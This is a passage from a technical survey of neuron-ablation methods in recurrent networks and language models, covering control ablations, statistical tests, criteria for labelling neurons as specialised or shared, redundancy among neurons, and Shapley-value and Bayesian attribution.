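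Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active, but a very low t-value means that a unit is reliably more active on easy arithmetic than on hard. Such a unit may well take part in arithmetic. A t-value near zero wouldn't show that a unit is irrelevant either, because a unit needed for every sum could be equally active on both. The damage from ablating the bottom units therefore casts doubt on the control as well as on the method for choosing the top units.

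In a small RNN, the weights are a better basis for calling a neuron irrelevant. Neurons 2 and 4 of the 432-parameter network, which track the largest number so far, receive only weak connections from the other fourteen neurons. Removing any one of those fourteen should hardly change the activity of neurons 2 and 4, even if it makes the network's answer wrong. These fourteen ablations can therefore serve as controls, and a large change in neurons 2 and 4 under any of them would count against ARC's account of the pair.

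### Tasks that should be spared

A task that the ablation leaves intact controls for general damage and provides half of a double dissociation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports such a test on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models, removing the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The difference was clearest for language neurons (20.4% within the domain and less than 0.5% outside it) and weaker for social reasoning neurons (7.9% and 2.0%).

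These results look much more selective than those of Jamaa and colleagues. One likely reason is that the researchers chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, not by how strongly the neurons responded. The four domains also had similar accuracy before ablation, from 81% to 85%. Otherwise, an easy task might seem spared only because the network had a larger margin before it started making errors.

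In a network with only one task, a control ablation needs a group of sequences whose answers should not change. By ARC's formulas, neurons 6 and 7 of the 432-parameter network end with the same value unless the ninth number is the largest of the ten, because neuron 6 leaves that number out of its maximum. Overwriting neuron 6's final value with neuron 7's should therefore change the answer only when the ninth number is the largest, which happens in about 10% of sequences. Changes on many of the other sequences would mean that the formulas miss something important. Zeroing neuron 6 would be a much less selective test because the neuron is active at the last step on about 89% of sequences.

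### A disturbance of equal size

Zeroing a neuron with activity h changes it by −h, and doubling it changes it by +h. The two changes are equally large on every sequence, but doubling preserves everything the neuron's activity says about the sequence. In the hand-built two-neuron network, the equations give these accuracies when one step is changed and ties break at random:

| Change to neuron A | At step 0 | At step 1 |
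|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 87.5% | 75% |
| Doubled | 94.9% | 100% |

At step 1, doubling A increases the margin of some correct answers and never changes an answer. Zeroing A changes it by the same amount but loses 25 points, so that loss is not a general effect of a change of that size. At step 0, doubling makes the network treat a positive first number x_0 as 2x_0, so it errs whenever x_1 lies between x_0 and 2x_0. The loss is 5.1 points, even though no information is missing, because the next step compares the stored value with x_1 at a fixed scale.

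Doubling tests a change in only one direction and leaves a silent neuron silent. It would still help identify a network as fragile as the chaotic reservoirs, where doubling would probably be about as harmful as zeroing.

Matching the size of two disturbances is easy to get wrong when they involve many neurons. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing one meaningful direction from a layer's output degraded performance 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length. But removing a direction deletes all the activity along it, and the amount of activity can differ greatly between directions of the same length. The ratio therefore reflects both the importance of the information removed and the size of the disturbance.

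Hawes and Nolan found that fixing one weak pattern of activity (the sixth principal component) at zero lowered reward on trials without a visual cue by 93%, yet the network's activity stayed within its usual range. To show what an abnormal state looks like, they applied a non-specific disturbance, multiplying every recurrent weight by 1.1. Reward fell to 12.8% and activity moved far outside the usual range, so their check could detect an abnormal state.

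### Putting the signal back

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) combined a random control with a restoration test. They removed grammatical information from the internal vectors of the language model BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. For the random control, they removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. For the restoration test, they supplied the correct grammatical labels and retrained the later layers to use them. If accuracy returned, the loss of those labels was enough to explain the damage.

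Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the procedure with different removal methods. The results for one kind of grammatical information, the relations between words in a sentence, were:

| Removal method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | After random removal | With labels restored |
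|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, the original method | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% | 87.06% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% | 96.75% |

The intact model scored 94.12%. INLP lowered accuracy greatly, but random removal lowered it more, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used the grammatical information. Mean projection lowered accuracy far less and passed both controls. Restored accuracy can exceed the original because the labels themselves help the model. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to intact vectors raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and the higher score is the fairer target for a restoration test.

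In a small RNN, the researcher can add a signal directly to a neuron's pre-activation without retraining. Replacing the cut recurrent input with the exact values recorded from the intact run must restore the original logits, so this tests only the code. Restoring just the quantity named in the hypothesis is more informative. For neuron 4, the researcher cuts the recurrent input at every step, calculates the largest earlier number (or zero) directly from the sequence, and adds its negative to the pre-activation. Any accuracy that doesn't return must depend on recurrent input that ARC's formula leaves out. As a control, the researcher can repeat this with the maximum from a different sequence.

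### Sixteen neurons

Controls are difficult in small networks because there are few neurons to compare. The hand-built network is the extreme case, since the only control for A is its mirror image, B. Removing either one lowers accuracy to 68.75%. When removing a control neuron does as much damage as removing the neuron being tested, the tested neuron isn't unusually important, but both may still be essential.

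In a sixteen-neuron network, each neuron has fifteen possible controls, and perhaps none of them matches it. Of the five neurons ARC has described, only neuron 2 lacks feedforward input. Testing every neuron and reporting all sixteen results avoids the need to choose controls.

One network provides limited evidence. If a hypothesis names in advance which of the sixteen neurons is most damaging to remove, it has a 1 in 16 chance of being right by luck in one network, but only a 1 in 256 chance in two separately trained networks. AlgZoo supplies five more networks on which to repeat the test, with the same architecture and trained from seeds 0 to 4. ARC expects the default one to be fairly similar to its 432-parameter example but has not analysed it.

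Neuron 4 in one network has no special relation to neuron 4 in a network trained from a different seed. The researcher therefore needs a rule for identifying the corresponding neuron by its weights, and must apply it before seeing the ablation results. For the pair that tracks the maximum, the rule could be to find a neuron that has almost no input weight, excites itself, and inhibits a partner that excites it. If a network has no such pair, it may have learned a different solution.

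### Sampling error and multiple tests

For an accuracy p measured on n independent sequences, the standard error is

    sqrt(p × (1 - p) / n) = sqrt(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) = 0.0021

or about 0.2 percentage points. Testing the intact and ablated networks on the same sequences allows a more precise, paired comparison, which depends only on the sequences where one network is right and the other wrong. Let b be the number that the ablation turns from right to wrong, and c the number it turns from wrong to right:

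    drop in accuracy = (b - c) / n
    standard error   = sqrt(b + c - (b - c)^2 / n) / n

With b = 120 and c = 80, accuracy drops by 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.14. The drop is 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.3 for separate samples. If the ablation had no net effect, each of the 200 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of about 0.006.

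Testing sixteen neurons makes a chance finding more likely. With a threshold of 0.05 and independent tests, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%, if no neuron matters. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0031, so the result above would no longer count as significant. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, stopping at the first failure. If ten other neurons have already passed, the threshold for the eleventh is 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and the same result passes. Tests of separate inputs and time steps also count towards the total.

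Keane, who commented on ARC's post, found that the 432-parameter network reached 100% accuracy when he or she set every number in the input sequence except the two largest to zero. Since the network makes no baseline errors on these sequences, any error after an ablation is a new one. But the sequences are unlike the network's usual inputs, so they can supplement the ordinary test set but not replace it.

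### Repeating over training seeds

Generating sequences takes very little compute, and a million of them would reduce the standard error to 0.02 points. At that precision even a trivial effect can be statistically significant, and the result still describes only one trained network. A claim about how networks solve the task needs several networks, each counted as a single observation.

Some ablation findings hold up well when the network is retrained. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports ten further training runs of a model that repeats words. In each run, only two to four units had an effect above 20% when removed, and the ablated models made the same kind of error, ending words too early. Hawes and Nolan trained 54 network designs with three seeds each, but only about half of the networks learned the task well enough to keep.

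With few seeds, the usual standard-error bars can understate the uncertainty. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026), researchers rewrote the recurrent matrix of 64-neuron RNNs in different coordinates, then zeroed parts of it. On a memory task, one of these ablations raised the error by 0.094, with a standard error of 0.009 over three seeds. A 95% confidence interval from three observations extends 4.3 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 0.05 to 0.13. Five seeds reduce the multiplier to 2.8, and ten reduce it to 2.3.

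Comparing the intact and altered versions of each seed helps here too. *Recurrent Temporal Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Unsupervised Encoders for Biomechanical Movement Sequences* (2026) describes ten pairs of models trained from the same seeds, with and without recurrent connections. Their average test errors were 539 and 538. The researchers calculated that recurrence could have improved the error by at most about 3.5%. This experiment retrained the models without recurrence, so it shows that training can reach a similar error without it. Cutting the recurrent connections of a model already trained to use them might still increase its error greatly.

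## Labelling neurons as specialised or shared

A sweep over the whole test set gives one loss per neuron, which shows how much the network depends on that neuron but not for which tasks or kinds of input. Labelling the neuron as specialised or shared requires its losses in at least two tasks, or on at least two kinds of input within one task.

### The table of neurons and conditions

The results fit in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition (a task or kind of input). Each entry is the intact network's accuracy in that condition minus its accuracy without that neuron.

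For the hand-built two-neuron network, the larger number can come first in one condition (x_0 > x_1) and second in the other (x_1 > x_0). The losses below, in percentage points, follow from the network's equations, assuming standard Gaussian inputs and ties broken at random.

| Neuron removed | Steps | Loss when the largest comes first | Loss when the largest comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 0 only | 25 | 0 |
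| A | Step 1 only | 0 | 50 |
| A | Both | 12.5 | 50 |
| B | Step 0 only | 0 | 25 |
| B | Step 1 only | 50 | 0 |
| B | Both | 50 | 12.5 |

Removing neuron A at step 1 leaves a tie whenever x_1 is larger and changes nothing otherwise. Removing it at step 0 causes errors when x_1 lies between zero and x_0, so only when the largest number comes first. Because A is specialised for a different condition at each step, a label should state the steps at which the researcher removed the neuron.

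The label also depends on how the researcher divides the sequences. If the researcher divides them by the sign of the first number, removing A at both steps causes a loss of 25 points when x_0 is positive and 37.5 when it is negative, and the two figures swap for B. Both neurons then look largely shared. If the researcher divides the sequences by the overall size of their numbers (say, by x_0² + x_1²), the loss is 31.25 points in every cell, because multiplying both numbers by the same positive factor never changes an answer, with or without the neuron.

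Narrow conditions show larger losses than broad ones. For example, zeroing neuron 4 of the 432-parameter network at the last step can change the answer only on the roughly 10% of sequences that end in a new maximum. These make up 20% of the sequences in which the largest number comes after the second largest, and all of the sequences that end in their largest number. If the researcher ignored losses below 15 points, the neuron could never count as important on the whole test set, but it might in either narrower condition.

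### Two number units in a language model

The clearest published table for single neurons comes from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019). They studied an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of RNN in which gates control what each hidden neuron stores, keeps and passes on. The network had 1,300 hidden neurons in two layers and was trained to predict text from Wikipedia. They set each neuron to zero in turn and tested whether the network still gave a higher probability to the verb form that agreed with the subject. In "the boy near the cars greets", for example, the verb must agree with "boy", not the nearer noun, "cars".

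Each condition had 600 sentences with the same structure. Two neurons, 776 and 988, stood out. The table gives accuracy in percent for some conditions, and "small" means a reduction of less than 10%.

| Sentence type | Subject | Other noun | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the boy greets the guy" | singular | none before the verb | 100 | small | small |
| "the boy near the car greets the guy" | singular | singular | 99.2 | small | small |
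| Same structure | singular | plural | 87.2 | small | 54.2 |
| Same structure | plural | singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | small |
| Same structure | plural | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | small |
| "the boy near Pat greets the guy" | plural | singular | 68.9 | 39.9 | small |
| Mixed sentences from real text | mixed | mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | small |

Lakretz and colleagues called neuron 776 the plural unit and neuron 988 the singular unit because removing each one substantially hurt performance only with subjects of that number. The neurons' gates also supported these names, since each neuron stored the subject's number when the subject appeared and kept later nouns from overwriting it until the verb.

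Whether a neuron appeared to matter depended on the test sentences. On simple sentences, removing any single neuron did no measurable harm, so the singular and plural units would both have seemed unimportant. On the mixed sentences, only removing the plural unit had a clear effect. The roles of both units appeared only in harder sentences built for the purpose. With two adverbs before the verb ("the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy"), removing the singular unit cut accuracy on singular subjects from 98.7% to 82%, and removing the plural unit cut accuracy on plural subjects from 99.3% to 79.2%. The largest drops came when a second noun matched the wrong verb form.

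Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings held in networks trained from other random seeds. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), repeated the single-neuron ablations in 19 more networks and found a less extreme pattern in Italian, where no single removal reduced a network to chance. Gender agreement was still concentrated in very few neurons, however. Removing the three most damaging of the 1,300 lowered average accuracy to 56% and 52% in the two difficult conditions.

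### Thresholds and the third label

To turn losses into labels, the researcher has to decide how large a loss must be to matter and how much larger one loss must be than another. A workable rule is:

    no measurable effect = every loss is below the minimum that matters
    specialised          = one loss is above the minimum and exceeds
                           all the others by a set margin
    shared               = at least two losses are above the minimum,
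                           and none exceeds the others by the margin

A neuron that fits none of these descriptions should stay unlabelled. The margin matters because a single cut-off exaggerates small differences. With a 10-point cut-off and no margin, a neuron with losses of 11 and 9 points would count as specialised.

Separate significance tests for each condition can mislead in the same way, so a claim of specialisation needs a test of the difference between conditions. Suppose ablating a neuron causes a loss of 2.4 points in one condition and 1.4 in another, each with a standard error of 0.8. Only the first loss is significant at the usual 5% level. But the difference between them is 1.0 with a standard error of √(0.8² + 0.8²), or 1.1, so there is no good evidence that the neuron matters more in the first condition.

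Another approach is to compare each neuron with the rest of the network. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* counts a loss as significant if it lies more than three standard deviations from the average over all 1,300 neurons. In one analysis, two neurons met this threshold when a plural noun came between a singular subject and its verb, and four met it in the reverse condition.

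This rule works poorly in a network of sixteen neurons. If ablating either of two neurons does equal damage and ablating any of the other fourteen does none, each of the two lies √(14/2), or about 2.6, standard deviations from the average, so neither can pass, however great the damage. A fixed minimum, such as two percentage points, avoids this problem.

The third label, "no measurable effect", describes a test result rather than a property of the neuron. The neuron may be silent on the test inputs, another neuron may compensate for its removal, or the effect may be too small to detect. Stating the largest loss consistent with the data, such as "less than 0.3 points in both conditions", gives a stronger finding than "not significant".

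The rule for breaking ties can also change a label. If ties go to the first position, A in the hand-built network gets the third label at step 1. Removing B at the same step causes a 100-point drop when the largest number comes first, which makes B look like the most specialised neuron possible.

### Allowing for task difficulty

A floor effect can make a neuron look specialised for whichever condition the intact network performs better on. In a two-way choice, an ablation that reduces the network to guessing lowers accuracy by only 10 percentage points if the intact network was right 60% of the time, but by 50 points if it was right 100% of the time.

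One correction divides the loss by the distance between intact accuracy and chance:

    normalised loss = (intact − ablated) / (intact − chance)

A normalised loss of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that accuracy has fallen to chance. For the plural unit, with chance at 50%, normalising reverses the order of two conditions. The raw loss is larger with another noun in between (44.0 points) than with a name in between (29.0 points), but the normalised loss is smaller (1.05 compared with 1.53).

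A value above 1 means that the network's accuracy has fallen below chance, so it gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. This may happen because, without the plural unit, the network relies on a group of ten neurons that Lakretz and colleagues found to encode the number of the most recent noun.

Normalising also magnifies noise. When intact accuracy is 55% and chance is 50%, a standard error of 1 point becomes 0.2 on the normalised scale. It is usually better to drop such a condition, or to choose test inputs so that the intact network is about equally accurate in every condition. In easy conditions, accuracy can stay high despite damage, but the logit margin will often fall.

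### The double dissociation index

A double dissociation involves four losses. Each of the two neurons (or groups) has an on-target loss, in the condition it is supposed to serve, and an off-target loss, in the other condition. The double dissociation index combines the four into one number:

    index = max(0, smaller on-target loss − larger off-target loss)

Suppose the on-target losses are 40 and 30 points, and the off-target losses are 5 and 10. The index is the smaller on-target loss minus the larger off-target loss, which is 30 − 10 = 20 points, or 0.20. One very selective neuron therefore can't produce a high score alone.

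In the hand-built network, A and B score 0.50 when removed at step 1 and 0.375 when removed at both steps. The LSTM's plural and singular units score at least 0.23 on sentences with two conflicting nouns, because the smaller on-target loss is 33 points and both off-target losses are below 10.

An index of zero can mean that neither removal had an effect, that both removals ruined performance in both conditions, or that only one of the two neurons was selective. The researcher should therefore report the four losses alongside the index.

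A high index can also mislead if each condition has its own correct answer. In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) trained an RNN to judge which of two noisy stimuli had the higher average, and sorted its neurons into four groups by how their activity correlated. Cutting the first group's connections to the output reduced accuracy to nearly 0% when stimulus 1 was the right answer and had no effect when stimulus 2 was. Cutting the second group's connections did the reverse.

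This is a clean double dissociation within one task, but it shows only that the groups support different answers, not that they perform different computations. A network that always answered "stimulus 2" would also score 0% on the first kind of trial and 100% on the second.

The two-number problem has the same weakness, because the order of the numbers determines the correct position. With ten numbers, a researcher can fix the correct position at 4, for example, and compare sequences in which the largest number comes before position 4 with those in which it comes after. A neuron that only favours position 4 should then matter in both conditions.

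### Fractional task variance

Researchers often label neurons by their activity before removing any of them. A common measure starts with a neuron's task variance, the variance of its activity across the inputs of a task, averaged over time steps. Fractional task variance compares two tasks:

    FTV(A, B) = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

The index runs from −1, for a neuron whose activity varies only in task B, to +1, for one whose activity varies only in task A. A value near zero means the activity varies about equally in both tasks.

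For neuron A of the hand-built network, the two orders of the numbers can serve as the two tasks. The values again follow from the equations:

| Steps | Variance, largest second | Variance, largest first | Fractional task variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.45 | −0.70 |
| Step 1 | 0.73 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Average of both | 0.40 | 0.22 | +0.29 |

Taken separately, the two steps show that A changes roles, as the ablations did. Averaging them makes A look largely shared and hides the change.

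Fractional task variance measures a neuron's activity, not its causal effect. A neuron with no outgoing connections can score +1, although removing it changes nothing. Conversely, a neuron that holds a constant value throughout a task has no variance there, even if the network depends on that value. When a neuron is silent in both tasks, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Such a neuron belongs under the third label, at least for these inputs.

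Saha and colleagues directly compared activity with ablation. They measured each neuron's fractional task variance and classed 74% of the neurons in their softplus networks and 30% of those in their tanh networks as specialised for one of two tasks. Ablating these apparently specialised neurons produced a double dissociation only in the softplus networks. In the tanh networks, it impaired the other task too much.

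### Clusters in networks with many tasks

Fractional task variance comes from a 2019 experiment in which neuroscientists trained RNNs with 256 hidden neurons on 20 tasks. Some tasks required the network to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and the "anti" tasks required it to respond in the opposite direction. Others involved comparing stimuli, remembering them over a delay or deciding whether they matched. A separate input indicated which task to perform.

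The researchers calculated every neuron's task variance in all 20 tasks, divided each neuron's variances by its highest one, and grouped neurons with similar profiles. They excluded neurons whose variances added up to less than 0.001. This gave about 15 clusters in their example network. Removing one cluster at a time showed that one was specialised for the anti tasks and two others for decisions about stimuli, one for each of two stimulus channels.

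They looked more closely at a pair of tasks in which the network had to use one channel and ignore the other. Neurons with more than 90% of their combined variance in one task formed a specialised group, and those with between 40% and 60% in each formed a shared group. Removing a specialised group made the network fail at that group's task, while removing the shared group impaired all the decision tasks. The activity-based labels therefore predicted the effect of removing a whole group, but the experiment doesn't show that each neuron deserves its group's label.

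Some pairs of tasks can't produce a double dissociation. In the same network, every neuron that was selective in a simple decision task was also selective in a version with a delay. Removing neurons used only for the delay could harm the delayed task alone, but removing any other neuron wouldn't harm the simple task alone. The index would be close to zero even though some neurons were specialised.

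In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated why the damage in the 2019 experiment was so selective. They trained networks on 15 of the tasks, with simplified inputs, and calculated each neuron's variance separately for the stimulus, memory and response periods of every task. Neurons clustered by the kind of computation a period required. They call these computations dynamical motifs, recurring patterns of activity that do a particular job. For example, several tasks used the same ring of stable states to store a direction during a delay.

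In a network of 128 neurons, removing the cluster for delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In two memory tasks, the removal barely changed the network's stable states while the stimulus was on, but during the response period it stopped those states from moving to where they could drive the output. Five other example lesions affected anti responses, each of the two stimulus channels, memory for categories and memory for directions, and harmed mainly the tasks that relied on those functions.

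Driscoll and colleagues thus confirmed that cluster lesions can be selective, but changed the account of what the clusters are specialised for. The delayed-response cluster is shared if the columns of the table are tasks, because removing it harms several of them, but specialised if the columns are motifs. Adding a few similar tasks to the test set could likewise change a neuron's label from "specialised" to "shared" even though the network is the same.

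Researchers also have to choose where to separate clusters. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off is arbitrary, and they removed two neighbouring clusters together for both memory lesions. Clustering is unnecessary in a sixteen-neuron network because the researcher can report every neuron's row.

The clusters in the spiking networks of Pugavko and colleagues divide less neatly into specialised and shared. Cluster 1 is clearly shared, since removing it did the most damage on nearly every task. Some of the twelve tasks depended mainly on one or a few clusters, while for one of the simplest tasks, lesions to different clusters did similar damage. A cluster could also matter much more for a task in one stimulus channel than for the same task in the other, so a label based on one channel might not apply to the other.

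### Activation functions and training

The activation function strongly affects how many neurons look specialised. In the 2019 study, researchers trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the activation function influenced the number of clusters more than any other setting they varied. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU had over five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that replaces negative values with zero, had only two, the minimum the method allowed.

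Driscoll and colleagues attribute specialised neurons to positive activity. To keep two computations from interfering, a network can use activity patterns that are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero:

    g_1 h_1 + g_2 h_2 + ... + g_n h_n = 0

If activities cannot be negative, neither can the terms in this sum, so every term must be zero. Each neuron can then be active in at most one of the two patterns. With tanh, activities can be negative, so patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both use both neurons. Training in the 2024 experiment also penalised high activity, which further pushed the activity of unneeded neurons towards zero.

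The two experiments gave different results for the rectified version of tanh. The 2019 researchers found few clusters with it and linked clustering to functions without an upper limit. Driscoll and colleagues found that networks with non-negative activation functions, including rectified tanh, had many neurons with little variance in most task periods. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different tasks, penalties and measures. Driscoll and colleagues also found similar clusters of task periods in tanh networks, but in combinations of neurons rather than individual ones. Later work by Saha and colleagues supports this finding.

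Training can change the labels even when the activation function stays the same. Pugavko and colleagues trained some networks with a penalty on high firing rates and others without one. When there was no penalty, about half the neurons were silent, and the active ones divided clearly into those that fired during the stimulus and those that fired during the response. With the penalty, nearly all the neurons were active and many took part in several tasks.

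Whether a network learns its tasks together or in sequence also affects how many neurons specialise. In the 2019 study, networks trained on all the tasks together had many specialised neurons for the two tasks with competing stimulus channels. When networks learned the tasks one after another, with protection for the weights that earlier tasks relied on, most neurons took part in both of those tasks.

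## Ablating neurons together to find redundancy

A neuron whose removal has no measurable effect may still contribute to the network's answers, because another neuron may supply the same information. Removing neurons one at a time can't detect this redundancy.

Suppose a network has to output yes or no, and yes is correct on half the inputs. Neurons A and B both output 1 when the correct answer is yes and 0 when it is no. The readout adds them and outputs yes if the sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either neuron alone lowers the sum on a yes input from 2 to 1, which still exceeds 0.5, so accuracy stays at 100%. Removing both makes the sum 0 on every input, so the network always outputs no and accuracy falls to 50%.

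### The pair interaction score

The pair interaction score compares the joint removal with the two single removals:

    score = change without both − (change without A + change without B)

Each change is the accuracy after removal minus the intact accuracy, so a loss is negative. The interaction between two neurons is calculated in the same way as the interaction between a neuron's two inputs. In the yes-or-no network, the interaction is −50 − (0 + 0) = −50 points.

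A negative score means that removing both neurons does more damage than the sum of the single removals, as happens when either neuron can compensate for the loss of the other. A score near zero means that the damage is additive, though two neurons that have no effect also score zero. A positive score means that removing both does less damage than the sum, because the first removal has already done part of the damage that the second would do.

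The hand-built two-neuron network has a positive score (accuracies in percent, with ties broken at random):

| Network | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Score | Shapley share of each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | −50 | 25 |
| Hand-built network | 100 | 68.75 | 68.75 | 50 | +12.5 | 25 |

The Shapley shares are identical because in both networks two interchangeable neurons split a loss of 50 points equally. A share of 25 therefore doesn't show whether the network can work without the neuron, so the researcher should also report the interaction score.

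The score is +12.5 when the neurons are removed at both steps and exactly zero when they are removed at either step alone. Removing A lowers accuracy by 25 points at the last step alone and by 31.25 at both steps, so the earlier step adds 6.25. The same is true of B. But removing both neurons at the last step already leaves the network guessing, so removing them at the earlier step as well lowers accuracy no further. The score is the sum of the two 6.25-point drops that are missing when both neurons are removed together.

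Saturation can also occur when one neuron depends on another. In the 432-parameter network, zeroing neuron 4 at every step also silences neuron 2, so removing both should do no more damage than removing neuron 4 alone. The pair's score should therefore be positive and equal to the loss from removing neuron 2 alone.

*ApproxBrain* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated walking circuit with wiring based on a biological connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Removing either of two neurons made the circuit fail, and removing the other as well had almost no further effect. The study notes that this result is consistent with a serial pathway but doesn't establish one.

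Its score for that pair is −0.89, with the sign reversed because it subtracts damage rather than changes in performance. Papers also use the terms differently, so it is safer to check the formula. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses "redundancy" for features whose joint ablation has less effect than the sum of the effects of ablating them separately, which is called saturation here.

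candle-mi runs the pair sweep on AlgZoo networks. It zeroes both neurons at every step and uses the sign convention given above. For sixteen neurons there are 120 pairs, so the sweep takes 137 runs, including the intact network and the single removals.

The tool doesn't calculate a standard error, but this is easy to add. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, each sequence has its own score:

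    intact + without both − without A − without B

The standard error is the standard deviation of these scores divided by the square root of the number of sequences. With 120 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.05/120, or about 0.0004.

### Backups that are normally silent

In the yes-or-no network, both neurons are active at the same time, but a backup neuron can also stay silent until the main one is removed. If neuron A holds a signal s and neuron B computes ReLU(s − A), B is zero while A is intact and becomes s when A is ablated. (In an RNN, B would receive A's value from the previous step.) B therefore appears to have no function in the intact network.

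*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant component. Its example is the GPT-2 small circuit that works out which of two people received something. Removing the three attention heads that normally supply the name lowered the logit margin by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

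The method measures each candidate's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at finding the eight backups (chance is 0.5), against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so in a large model the method needs far fewer runs than testing every pair.

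Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested the same backups by replacing heads' activity with values from a different prompt. For four of the eight, the effect grew once the main heads were removed, in one case from 0.05 to 0.31. Three others had about the same effect either way. Those three do a similar job to the main heads but, by this test, don't compensate when the main heads are removed.

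### Testing every subset

Ablating neurons in pairs can miss redundancy among three or more neurons. If the yes-or-no network had three identical neurons, removing any two would not reduce accuracy, so every pair score would be zero. Only removing all three would reduce accuracy to 50%.

Sixteen neurons have 65,536 subsets, counting the empty one. Running the 432-parameter network on one sequence takes about 2,900 multiplications, so testing every subset on 10,000 sequences takes about 1.9 trillion, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The function candle-mi uses for ablation takes an on-off flag for each neuron, so it can test any subset.

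Testing each neuron's feedforward and recurrent inputs separately gives 32 inputs for sixteen neurons. These have 4.3 billion subsets, too many to test every one.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested all 64 subsets of a group of six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. These neurons, spread over six layers, make the model favour words beginning with a vowel when the previous word is "an". For each subset, the researchers zeroed the other neurons in those layers, except four that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the intact model's, which is zero when the two are identical.

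| Neurons removed from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layer 14 and layer 5 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14, layer 5 and layer 12 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron is the strongest of the six, since keeping only that one gives a divergence of 0.68. But the other five can replace it almost completely, and just two of them (in layers 5 and 12) bring the divergence down to about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Not every group is this redundant. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

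### Shapley values over many neurons

Tens of thousands of subset scores need a summary. The Shapley value, which averages a neuron's extra loss over all orders of removal, provides one for any number of neurons. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives the equivalent formula over subsets:

    share of i = (1/N) × sum over S of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

N is the number of neurons, S runs over every set of neurons that leaves out i, and V(S) is the accuracy when only the neurons in S remain. C(N−1, |S|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as S. If three identical neurons share the yes-or-no task, each gets 16.7 points, even though removing any one or two of them doesn't lower accuracy.

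*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced this approach to neuroscience as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. Early versions needed the network's performance, or an estimate of it, for every combination of lesions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) presents variants that need less computation and applies them to networks of up to 100 elements that control simulated agents searching for food.

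Sampling removal orders at random reduces the number of runs. Each order of N neurons takes N runs, one per removal, so 1,000 orders of 100 neurons take 100,000 runs, compared with about 10^30 for all subsets. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders for their network that plays Space Invaders. Neuron 0 came out as the most influential, although removing it alone did no harm.

*Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units* (Dixit, 2025) extends the method to compute each unit's contribution to each output separately, and applies it to models as large as the 56-billion-parameter Mixtral-8x7B. In an AlgZoo network, computing a neuron's contribution to each logit could show which positions' logits it raises.

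### Bayesian ablation

A Shapley value reduces each neuron to one number. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, instead calculate a probability for every set of units, given that the network performs the task correctly. They describe each set by a mask, a list with 1 for each unit they keep and 0 for each unit they zero. All masks start out equally likely, and a mask that leaves accuracy at p gets a weight of

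    p / (1 − p)

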